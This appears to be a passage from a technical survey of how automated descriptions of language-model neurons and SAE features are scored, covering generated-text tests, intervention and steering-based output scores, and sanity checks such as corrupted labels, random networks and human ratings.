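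The AUC formula printed in CoSy uses the same strict inequality. This matters little for image neurons whose activations are averaged over many positions, because exact ties are rare, but for an SAE feature it would change the 0.55 in the table to 0.10.

### What a generator can and cannot write

Generators tend to write typical examples. FADE tries to counter this by prompting for variety, and one of the sample texts in its prompt includes typing errors. Repeated requests can still return the same few situations in different words, and removing exact duplicates won't fix this. A test with 50 texts may then provide far less evidence than 50 distinct examples would, and a feature that responds as described to typical examples gets a high score however it responds to other texts.

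A correct description can also fail because the generated text has the wrong form. One GPT-2 feature in Boggust and colleagues' study fires on days of the week within full sentences. When the description was just "days of the week", written in the study's notation, many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. A wordier description led them to write longer phrases, which activated it more strongly. A generator could easily make the same mistake.

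Some descriptions are hard to turn into test data at all:

- **Spelling.** A generator is likely to make mistakes on a description such as "words that contain 'ock'", as GPT-3.5 did in Huang and colleagues' audit. A dictionary search is more reliable.
- **Position.** For "the first word after a line break", the words hardly matter. A program can put arbitrary text in the right place, provided that nothing later in the pipeline strips out the line breaks.
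- **Long contexts.** A feature might respond to a name only when it first appeared several pages earlier. Generated texts are usually a sentence or two, and Boggust and colleagues' test examples are 32 tokens long, so the condition never arises and a correct description looks wrong.
- **Abstraction.** MILAN, an older method for describing image neurons, produces descriptions such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and even "nothing".

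MILAN's average AUC in CoSy was between 0.44 and 0.65 on six image models. CLIP-Dissect, which chooses from a list of common words and class names, averaged 0.78 to 0.95, and INVERT, which chooses from the dataset's labels, averaged 0.73 to 0.96. Kopf and colleagues think much of the reason for MILAN's low scores is probably that its abstract phrases are hard to draw. They add that a description nobody can picture is not much use to a person either. That is a fair reason to give "nothing" a low score, but a weaker one for "white areas", which a person can understand and a neuron might detect.

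Which of the two better methods scores higher depends on the statistic. INVERT chooses its descriptions by AUC, which may explain why it did best on that measure for most models. By mean activation difference, CLIP-Dissect scored higher on five of the six models, and its averages ranged from 1.29 to 4.98 across all six. Results from *LINE* (2026) call for similar caution because it uses CoSy as a benchmark and also generates concept images as part of its own method. A method that uses generated images to select descriptions may choose ones that image generators draw well, even if others are more accurate.

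Synthetic data can include text that a corpus lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 SAE features that Neuronpedia lists as dead and looked for inputs to activate them, starting from the words that each feature promotes or suppresses in the model's output. For each feature, they tried 150 sentences from Gemini and 1,450 random combinations of those words, and 576 features activated at least once. Gemini's sentences activated only 70 of these, while a start-of-text marker followed by a single word activated 423. The sentences were based on descriptions of the features' output, which may have been a poor guide to the inputs that activate them, but the result still suggests that evaluators should not rely on fluent sentences alone.

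The problem with "won't stop" is larger for polysemantic features. The generator writes about the concept in the description, so the generated set never includes a second concept that the description omits. This is why the description about names such as "Bryson" could score well on clarity while leaving out the neuron's other meanings. A low clarity score can hint at the omission if the other meanings are common, but not if an SAE feature has two rare meanings. A neuron that fires equally strongly on 30 per cent of natural sentences can't score above 0.70, because c is then 0.30. One feature illustrated in FADE responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers both its clarity and its purity.

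### Low clarity with good purity

The SAE feature for "under someone's belt" had high purity but low clarity, because its description, "belt", fits the passages where the feature fires but leads a generator to write about leather and buckles.

Puri and colleagues found other cases like it. One feature's description emphasises the token "self" in object-oriented programming. The description scored 0.93 for responsiveness and 0.81 for purity but low for clarity, because the feature fires on only some instances of "self". The condition that distinguishes those instances is missing from the description and wasn't obvious from the examples either.

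Such errors become more common as SAEs grow. For Gemma 2 2B, average clarity fell from 0.57 with about 16,000 features to 0.46 with about 65,000, while purity fell only from 0.69 to 0.66. Boggust and colleagues found the same pattern at these two sizes with different descriptions. Those from a prompt based on Paulo and colleagues' method fell from 0.59 to 0.45 on clarity but only from 0.86 to 0.85 on detection. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE divides concepts more finely, so text written from a slightly inaccurate description can activate a feature in the small SAE but miss its narrower counterpart in the large one. Someone who looked only at detection would think the larger SAE was about as easy to describe as the smaller one.

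Low clarity alone doesn't prove that the description is at fault, since the generator may have misread it or the feature may be erratic. Low clarity combined with good purity suggests that the description has the right topic or word but lacks a condition. The next step is to compare the generated texts that failed to activate the feature with the natural passages that did.

### Vague wording and structured descriptions

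When a description contains a phrase such as "related to", its scope depends on how the generator interprets it. Explainers may use these phrases partly because of OpenAI's explainer prompt, which Boggust and colleagues reproduce. Two of the prompt's three sample answers are "words related to physical medical conditions" and "phrases related to community". In the examples for the first, the neuron fires only on "arrest" in "cardiac arrest". A generator that followed the description literally would write about fevers and broken legs, but nothing in the examples suggests that the neuron would fire on them.

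Boggust and colleagues' alternative, the semantic regex, replaces free wording with a small formal language. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" any form of a word, and a "field" any member of a category, such as colours. The explainer can put these in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional or restrict the whole to a context such as politics. The exact description of the "stop" feature would be

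([:symbol don't:] | [:symbol won't:]) [:symbol stop:]

They compared these with ordinary descriptions from two prompts, OpenAI's and the one based on Paulo and colleagues' method, on 100 features per layer.

| Features | Description | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 25,000 per layer | OpenAI's prompt | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| | Paulo-style prompt | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
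| | Semantic regex | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 per layer | OpenAI's prompt | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| | Paulo-style prompt | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| | Semantic regex | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 per layer | OpenAI's prompt | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| | Paulo-style prompt | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| | Semantic regex | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

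Semantic regexes have far higher clarity than the descriptions from OpenAI's prompt, but so do the ordinary sentences from the third prompt. It is therefore hard to credit the formal language with the improvement. The prompts also include different numbers of passages (5 in OpenAI's, 10 in the one for semantic regexes and 20 in the third), so vague wording is only one possible reason for the low scores of the descriptions from OpenAI's prompt.

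Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language. The clarity figures support this, but on purity semantic regexes trail the better of the two natural-language prompts by 0.12 to 0.19. With more than a thousand features in each comparison, that gap is too large to be chance. The experiment can't show what causes it. The regexes may be too narrow and leave out part of what the features respond to, or the judge may have misapplied a notation introduced only in the prompt, since Boggust and colleagues saw models make such mistakes.

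The evidence for structured descriptions is stronger when people are the readers. In the study by Boggust and colleagues, 24 AI practitioners wrote three phrases to fit each description and one that nearly fit. The score was the feature's strongest activation on the fitting phrases minus its activation on the near miss. Semantic regexes scored at least as well as ordinary descriptions on 9 of the 12 features. For a feature that fires on times followed by "p.m.", everyone who read the semantic regex included "p.m.", but one reader of the ordinary description took it to mean any time in the evening. The study used only features for which both descriptions were already accurate, so it tested how well people understood good descriptions but did not measure how often an explainer writes one.

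Formal notation doesn't remove every ambiguity. One feature fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but its semantic regex was just the field "musician". A generator given that regex could reasonably produce "guitarist", which probably wouldn't make the feature fire.

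## Scoring by effects on the model's output

A description can pass every test of a feature's activations and still be poor at predicting how steering with the feature will affect the model's output. Output-based tests change the activation while the subject model runs and check whether its output changes as the description suggests. OpenAI's ablation scoring does not make this check.

### Why a model may not use what a feature tracks

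A feature's activation is computed from earlier layers, so it doesn't show what effect the feature has through later layers. For example, a neuron may fire on every mention of a year while the later layers get the year from other neurons that carry the same information. Changing this neuron would then not change the dates the model writes.

Other features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues call these output features and give the example of a "reputation" feature from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Its activation-based description has a detection score of only 0.6, when guessing gives 0.5. The feature fires where the next word is likely to concern reputation, and such passages may have little else in common. To describe them, an explainer would have to predict when the model will mention reputation, which means approximating much of the model's own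 computation. The feature's effect on the output is simple enough to describe in one word.

### Interchange interventions

Huang and colleagues test whether a neuron carries a concept by copying its value from one input to another. For a neuron with the description "years", the test works as follows:

1. Choose a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after Y is".
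2. Run the model on a source input, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run it on a base input, "The year after 2023 is", with the recorded activation in place of the neuron's own.
4. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron made no difference.

In symbols, the description makes the claim that for every base input b and source input s,

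τ(M_{a←z}(b)) = τ(M(s))

where z is the value of neuron a on s, M_{a←z} is the model with that value inserted, and τ extracts the relevant behaviour from a run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the equation holds.

Huang and colleagues applied the test to groups of neurons in GPT-2 XL, using OpenAI's descriptions. They chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover 27 per cent of the descriptions, and wrote two tasks for each. One task asks the model to convert miles to kilometres, and another asks it to name the capital of a country. Each task had 256 pairs of inputs. The researchers replaced activations at the tokens that express the concept for neurons in the first 24 layers, and at the last token of the prompt for neurons in later layers.

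They then ranked the neurons in three ways and replaced the top K per cent of each ranking, for K from 1 to 100. The first ranking used the descriptions and their simulation scores, and the second was random. The third used a direct measure of how well each neuron's activation separated the concept's tokens from the other tokens in the test inputs.

On most tasks, neurons selected by description did about as well as random ones. The only exception was numbers, where they still did far worse than neurons selected by activation. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons by activation accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect, but that is still 1,280 of the 6,400 neurons in each layer of GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

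The activation ranking had an advantage because it used the test inputs. Its results still show that some neurons carried the concepts and that the descriptions failed to identify them. Using the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit would have worked about as well as choosing them at random.

The single-neuron result is weaker evidence against the descriptions, since even a perfect description would fail if no neuron could change the answer alone. A neuron that detects numbers may also play no part in comparing them, so its description could fail on a comparison task even though the model uses the neuron elsewhere. Huang and colleagues therefore treat one success as strong evidence for a description, while each failure only reduces confidence in it.

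### Intervention scoring

Interchange interventions need a suitable task for every concept, which is impractical for an SAE with 100,000 features. Paulo and colleagues instead let the subject model continue ordinary text, with and without an intervention on the feature, and measure how much the intervention helps a scorer to guess the description:

S = E_x [ E_i log p(z | i) − E_g log p(z | g) ]

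Here x is a prompt, z is the description, i is a continuation written during the intervention and g is one written without it. The researcher gives the base version of Llama 3.1 8B a continuation followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of" and records the probability of the description as the next words. Suppose the log-probability of "reputation" is −9.0 after g and −6.5 after i. Then S = 2.5, so the description is about 12 times as likely after i as after g.

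For each feature, Paulo and colleagues make 40 prompts by taking passages from across its range of activations and cutting each one off after the first token on which the feature fires. The intervention adds a constant to the feature's activation from the last prompt token onward. The explainer receives 10 of the prompts, along with the tokens whose probabilities the intervention raises most, and writes the description. For scoring, the subject model continues each of the other 30 prompts by up to 8 tokens, once with the intervention and once without.

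The size of that constant matters because a strong enough intervention is trivially easy to describe. If it makes the model write "reputation" after every prompt, the scorer will have no trouble guessing the description, but the result reveals little about what the feature does at normal strength. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed intervention strength, defined as

σ = E_x [ D_KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_I(· | x) ) ]

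D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here the distributions are the model's next-token probabilities without the intervention, p, and with it, p_I. A binary search adjusts the constant for each feature until σ is within 10 per cent of the target. The interventions then have about the same average size, but their effects can still differ in kind. One might slightly raise the probability of many related words, while another forces a single word after a few of the prompts.

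The score passed two basic checks. It was lower for features from a randomly initialised SAE than for those from a trained one, and lower for real features when their descriptions were shuffled. Scores were higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output.

In layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, meaning that features that were hard to describe by their inputs were, on average, slightly easier to describe by their effects. The correlation doesn't show that descriptions which did well on one test did badly on the other, because fuzzing tested descriptions written from activating passages, while intervention scoring tested descriptions written from changes in the output. In early layers there was little correlation, since nearly all the intervention scores were low. There was also little in layer 41, for reasons that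 Paulo and colleagues could not identify.

### Faithfulness

Puri and colleagues include an output test in FADE, which they call faithfulness. The subject model continues 50 random texts by 30 tokens each, at several settings of the feature. A judge then rates whether each continuation expresses the described concept. Let R be the list of shares of continuations that express it, one for each setting, and R₀ the share when the feature is set to zero. Then

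faithfulness = max( max(R) − R₀, 0 ) / (1 − R₀)

Suppose the concept appears in 5 per cent of continuations with the feature at zero and in 24 per cent at the most effective setting. Faithfulness is then (0.24 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.20. A score of 1 means that at some setting every continuation expressed the concept, and a score of 0 means that the concept appeared no more often at any setting than with the feature at zero.

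Puri and colleagues set the activation by multiplying a base value by −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 or 50. For a neuron, the base value is its own activation on the text. For an SAE feature, whose activation is usually zero, it is the highest activation found in the corpus.

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, average faithfulness was about 0.01 for neurons and 0.17 for SAE features. The neurons' averages in the other three layers tested were between 0.009 and 0.025. Part of the gap may come from the method, because multiplying by 10 has little effect on a neuron that is barely active on a random text, but raises an SAE feature to ten times its highest recorded value.

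A score of 0.01 could also arise by chance, because the formula takes the best of seven settings. Suppose the feature has no effect, the concept appears in 2 per cent of continuations at every setting, and the model samples new continuations each time. Average faithfulness would then be about 0.03, or about 0.015 if the concept appears in 0.5 per cent of continuations. The neurons' average is therefore no evidence that they affect the concepts in their descriptions.

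Taking the maximum also favours incoherent text. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check whether the steered continuations are grammatical or meaningful. If a large multiple makes the model repeat "belt" 30 times, the judge can reasonably rate the concept as clearly present, and that setting will determine the score. A researcher could have the judge rate fluency as well and ignore settings where the text is incoherent.

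Puri and colleagues also acknowledge that faithfulness works poorly for features that suppress a concept. If the concept normally appears in only 5 per cent of continuations, there is little to suppress, and the formula turns any decrease into zero. The negative multiples can detect such a feature only if reversing it promotes the concept, which may not happen. A better test would start from prompts that usually bring up the concept and measure how much the feature reduces it.

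To save computation, the experiments skipped the faithfulness test for any feature with clarity or responsiveness below 0.5. This is a poor rule for finding output features, because many of them, like the "reputation" feature, are hard to describe by their inputs. The threshold is adjustable, so researchers interested in steering can turn it off.

### Descriptions written from the output

An accurate description of the inputs that activate a feature can fail an output test, because the feature may affect the output in a different way. Suppose the "stop" feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but raising it makes the model write "believing" or "until". A judge who looks for the described pattern in the steered text would not find it, even though the description predicts the activations perfectly.

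Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore write some descriptions from evidence about the output. Their cheaper method, VocabProj, uses the unembedding matrix W_U, with which the model turns its final internal vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Applying the matrix to the feature's own direction v gives

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest values in w and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a description of what the feature promotes. This takes one matrix multiplication and no text. Their other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random prompts with and without a high fixed value for the feature, and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most on average. It measures an actual effect, whereas VocabProj only estimates what the feature would do if it acted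 directly on the output.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test a description by amplifying the feature while the subject model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". They do the same with two other features chosen at random. Each feature yields 12 short texts, from three prompts at four amplification strengths. They choose each strength to produce a fixed KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then reads the description and the three sets of texts, and chooses the set that matches the description.

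For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the main vector that passes from layer to layer), descriptions from activating passages passed 49.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for those from VocabProj and 54.9 per cent for those from TokenChange. Random guessing would give a pass rate of one third. If the judge guesses whenever it doesn't recognise the right set, it recognised the set for about 24 per cent of the activation-based descriptions and 35 per cent of those from VocabProj.

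The test is also fairly easy. The other two sets of texts are steered by random features and will usually be about something else, so a vague description can pass if it fits the right set better. Drawing the alternatives from features with similar directions would test precision better, just as passages from similar features make harder negatives in detection.

Puri and colleagues found the same pattern when they used FADE to score descriptions of SAE features. Lists of the ten words with the highest unembedding scores had an average faithfulness of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for the paper's own activation-based descriptions. The lists did worse on the input tests, with a clarity of 0.38 compared with 0.57. In another comparison in the paper, the activation-based descriptions had a faithfulness of 0.17 but the same averages on the other three measures, so small differences in faithfulness mean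 little.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the best results by combining both kinds of evidence. When they gave the explainer activating passages together with output tokens, its descriptions of Gemma 2 features scored 6 to 10 percentage points higher than those from the best single method on both the input and the output test. One feature, for example, fires mainly on text about business and competition, and amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Neither description alone explains the feature's role, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

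### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure how far a feature reflects its input and how far it drives the output, without using a written description. They start from a list ℓ of the 20 tokens that rank highest when they apply the unembedding matrix to the feature's direction, as in VocabProj. The input score is

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

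where T contains the most strongly activating token from each of 20 to 100 sentences. The score is high when the feature fires on the same tokens that it appears to promote.

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They take the token from ℓ with the best rank among the model's predictions, and calculate

P = (1 − r / |V|) × p

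S_out = P(with steering) − P(without steering)

where r is that token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The first term is close to 1 for any highly ranked token, so the score is mostly the increase in probability.

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

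Two features illustrate the difference. One fires on "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect on a sentence beginning "She saw a", and strong steering made the model repeat "school". The other has "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a well-chosen strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but steering too strongly made the model only repeat "hair".

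The "primary" feature does affect the output. Arad and colleagues observe that the model continues as if the previous word had been "primary", which explains the output "school". The output score doesn't capture this effect because it only measures effects on the tokens in ℓ, such as "Primary" itself. A low output score therefore doesn't prove that a feature has no effect.

Filtering by output score improved steering on average. Steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from ℓ across all sampled features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores above 0.9. This result is partly circular, since both measures depend on the same tokens. AxBench, in which a language model judges steered text, is a more independent test. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 on layer 20 of Gemma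 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 on layer 31.

In Arad and colleagues' experiments, filtered features scored 1.9 times as high as unfiltered ones on layer 20 and 1.2 times as high on layer 31. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their filtered features with the lower SAE scores that AxBench originally reported.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tested layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 2B and could not reproduce the gain. Their results imply that the filter did about 6 per cent worse than no filter, averaged over different shares of features kept. They used a different judge, different instructions and a different rule for choosing the steering strength, so they don't take this as a refutation of the result on the larger model. In their runs, average scores fell once the steering multiple exceeded 2, and at 3 or more the text was mostly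 repetition.

### An agent that describes both ends

Liu and colleagues built DAFI, a language-model agent that writes separate descriptions of the inputs that activate each SAE feature, the outputs the feature promotes, and the link between them. The agent can run new tests on the subject model and revise whichever description scores badly, for up to ten rounds. It usually intervenes on passages where the feature already fires, because it is meant to explain what the feature does in those contexts.

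The researchers revised their output score twice. The first version took the ten tokens whose logits rose most under the intervention and measured how many of them the description covered. A description that was broad enough to cover everything could get a perfect score. The second version used the top 30 tokens and added a penalty for covering tokens that the intervention suppressed. However, the size of the logit changes still varied between features and layers, so the third version also adjusts the steering for each feature. Its formula is

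S_out = Σ⁺ aᵥΔᵥ / Σ⁺ Δᵥ − Σ⁻ aᵥ|Δᵥ| / Σ⁺ Δᵥ

Δᵥ is the change in the logit of token v, and aᵥ is 1 if a judge decides the description covers v and 0 otherwise. Σ⁺ sums over the promoted tokens and Σ⁻ over the suppressed ones. Suppose an intervention raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1.5.

| Description (invented numbers) | Share of promoted tokens covered | Current output score |
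|---|---|---|
| Affectionate words | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Adjectives | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| English words | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The first version would have ranked "English words" highest, while the current one ranks "affectionate words" highest. But Liu and colleagues count a score of 0.5 as a pass, so all three descriptions would pass. A description that covers every token scores 1 minus the ratio of total suppression to total promotion, so the penalty for such a broad description is weak when the feature promotes much more than it suppresses.

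On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's output descriptions scored 0.667 on average, and TokenChange's scored 0.278. DAFI had used this score to revise its descriptions, whereas TokenChange writes each description once. DAFI's first drafts averaged 0.325 on the full set of 250 features, so most of its advantage comes from the revisions. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with 87.1 per cent of the pass decisions, but it saw the same token evidence. Prompts not used in the revisions would better test how much the descriptions had improved.

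Liu and colleagues then took the 215 features whose input and output descriptions had both passed, and compared what each feature fires on with what it promotes. The two differed in meaning for 70.7 per cent of the features. Most of these had an understandable link, as in a feature that fires on "tourism" and promotes place names such as Malibu and Kauai. For 7 per cent of the 215, they found no link. One such feature fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The exact percentages depend on judgment, since two researchers who independently labelled 40 features agreed on the type of link for only 70 per cent of them. Still, these results suggest that input descriptions are often a poor guide to what a feature will promote.

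### When the fault lies with the feature

A feature can get a low output score under any description if other features share its role. An SAE may split one concept into several features with similar directions, and changing only one of them may then have little effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features for steering only by how strongly their activations correlate with the target behaviour is suboptimal. Features with directions similar to that of the feature associated with the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, and the paper suggests adding these split features to the selection. Changing the group together could show an effect that a test of one feature misses.

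A researcher can test whether the description or the feature causes a low score by scoring several descriptions on the same steered texts, including one written from the output. If the output-based description scores well and the original does not, the feature has an effect that the original does not describe. If they all score about as low as descriptions borrowed from other features, rewording is unlikely to help, because the feature may have no effect of its own or one too diffuse to describe.

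## Testing the scores themselves

A low score can also result from a flaw in the scoring method. Researchers test a scoring method by applying it to cases where they already know something about the right answer. They can damage a correct description and see whether its score falls, describe features of a network that has learned nothing, compare scores with people's ratings, or score the same feature twice.

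### Corrupted descriptions

Making a correct description too narrow or too broad should lower its score. Oikarinen and colleagues checked this for 18 statistics, using inputs with known labels, which are 1 if the input fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. Their missing-labels test changes each 1 to 0 with probability 1/2. Their extra-labels test changes each 0 to 1 with probability n₁/(n − n₁), where n is the number of labels and n₁ is the number that were originally 1, so the number of 1s roughly doubles.

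Every statistic was put on a scale from 0 to 1, and a neuron's score counted as falling if it dropped by more than 0.001 on average. To pass, a statistic had to fall for more than 90 per cent of neurons in both tests. This had to hold for real neurons from vision and language models, and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

The next table shows how the two tests affect the exact description of the "stop" feature. This description fits 20 of 10,000 passages and scores 1.00 on every statistic before the damage. The last two columns give the share of real neurons whose score fell.

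| Statistic | "Stop", 10 labels left | "Stop", 40 labels | Real neurons, labels removed | Real neurons, labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 0.998 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy (as in detection) | 0.75 | 0.999 | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC of the activations (as in CoSy) | 0.999 | 0.75 | 52.8% | 100.0% |
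| Average precision of the activations (as in purity) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 0.58 | usually 1.00 | 87.8% | 60.3% |

(The "stop" figures in the last row assume a sample of all 20 firing passages and 20 random ones.)

Most failures occur on features that rarely fire. If a feature fires on 20 of 10,000 passages, doubling the labels adds 20 false alarms, which balanced accuracy divides by the 9,980 passages where the feature doesn't fire. For features that fire on fewer than about one input in 500, balanced accuracy drops by less than 0.001 and so fails the extra-labels test. On simulated neurons that fire on more than a tenth of inputs, every statistic except recall passed this test.

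Correlation passes because, for a rare feature, it is close to √(precision × recall). Each kind of damage halves either precision or recall, so the score falls to about 0.71 however rare the feature is. The thousands of passages that neither fit the description nor activate the feature barely affect the score. With top-and-random sampling, correlation fails the extra-labels test because the sample rarely includes any wrongly labeled passages.

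F1, cosine similarity, intersection over union and AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve) also passed. The statistic behind purity was borderline, failing only for simulated neurons that fire on half of all inputs. Spearman correlation failed both tests because most of the inputs it ranks produce no activation. Anthropic had used it with top-and-random sampling in *Towards monosemanticity*.

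Oikarinen and colleagues also argue that tests on generated inputs can only use statistics that fail the missing-labels test. A generator labels only the texts it writes, so nobody knows which other texts fit the description. The narrow "stop" description tied with the exact one on clarity for the same reason.

Real mistakes are less random than the ones in these tests. A description that is too broad, such as "the word 'stop'", usually also covers related passages. The researchers therefore repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories and got nearly identical results. A more serious limitation is that they used correct labels throughout, so the tests check the formula but not the simulator or judge, whose false alarms can lower the correlation of even an exact description.

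A further experiment scored many candidate concepts for neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and measured how consistently the right pairs ranked above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81, and correlation with top-and-random sampling 0.66. Precision and balanced accuracy, which had failed the label tests, both reached 0.80, almost as high as F1. Most of the wrong candidates were probably unrelated to the neuron, and nearly any statistic can reject those. The choice of statistic matters more when competing descriptions differ only in breadth.

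### Random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. A score that measures what a model has learned should be much lower for these models than for trained ones.

One study compared trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with the same models before training and with versions whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, it also ran the trained models on noise. Each token got a new random input vector every time it occurred, so a word such as "stop" never had the same vector twice.

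Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and judged the descriptions. Fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near chance. Detection scores and common measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations also did not distinguish trained models from random ones. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models, and Anthropic had earlier found that automated scores did distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

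The descriptions of the random models' features may well be accurate. A random network still turns the same token into the same input vector, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "stop", and "the word 'stop'" correctly describes it. The control removes this regularity, and its scores drop to chance. Fuzzing scores therefore depended on whether a feature could be described, but they could not show whether training had produced the feature.

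A measure of how many different tokens a feature responds to did separate the models. Heap and colleagues took the share pₜ of a feature's activation that falls on each distinct token t and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

With base-2 logarithms, a feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models, but in the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise. This fits the idea that later layers of a trained model contain more abstract features, although a feature that fires equally on eight unrelated tokens would also have an entropy of 3.

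Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the subject model trained and made part of the SAE random instead. They tried three versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each feature's direction stays at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when the feature should fire.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to the starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
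- **Frozen encoder.** Random weights determine which text activates each feature, and training adjusts only the firing threshold and the decoder.

The SAEs with random parts did almost as well as ordinary ones. In the main comparison, they scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, measured with a method that follows Paulo and colleagues', compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, which tests how precisely single features match known concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether the features allow targeted changes to the model's behaviour. The interpretability scores come from a single run, so the difference of 0.03 could be chance.

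The "random" controls can still learn. Gemma 2 2B, the main subject model, has activation vectors with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with another direction, such as that of a real concept, which leaves a lot of room for learning. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature fires, which is all that an input description covers. The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for such descriptions, because the threshold is the only part of the firing pattern that the researchers trained.

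Neither study shows that a particular high-scoring description is wrong. A reader who only wants to know when a feature fires can still use its score, though the score depends on the choice of test passages. But if a score of 0.90 is nearly as common among features of a random control as among ordinary ones, it is hardly evidence that the feature represents something the model has learned. Heap and colleagues make a similar distinction and don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features. They recommend routinely running a random baseline.

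Korznikov and colleagues found separate evidence that SAEs can miss the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, mostly the frequent ones, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Description scores would not reveal this problem, because they cover only the features an SAE has found.

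### Human ratings

Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. With so few descriptions, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and from 0.43 to 0.72 for detection, so fuzzing's lead over detection could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the lower correlations of surprisal and embedding.

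A score could also agree with human raters because both miss the same errors, for example if both rely only on top-activating examples. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid this in their study of image models by estimating the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of a concept over all inputs. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge whether the concept is present in each image.

Labelling the whole image set for one description, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. Importance sampling reduces the number of images. The researchers reduce the number of raters by combining their answers with a prior probability β that the concept is present. If α of m raters answer yes and each is wrong with probability η, the probability that the concept is present is

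P = β(1 − η)^α η^(m−α) / [β(1 − η)^α η^(m−α) + (1 − β) η^α (1 − η)^(m−α)]

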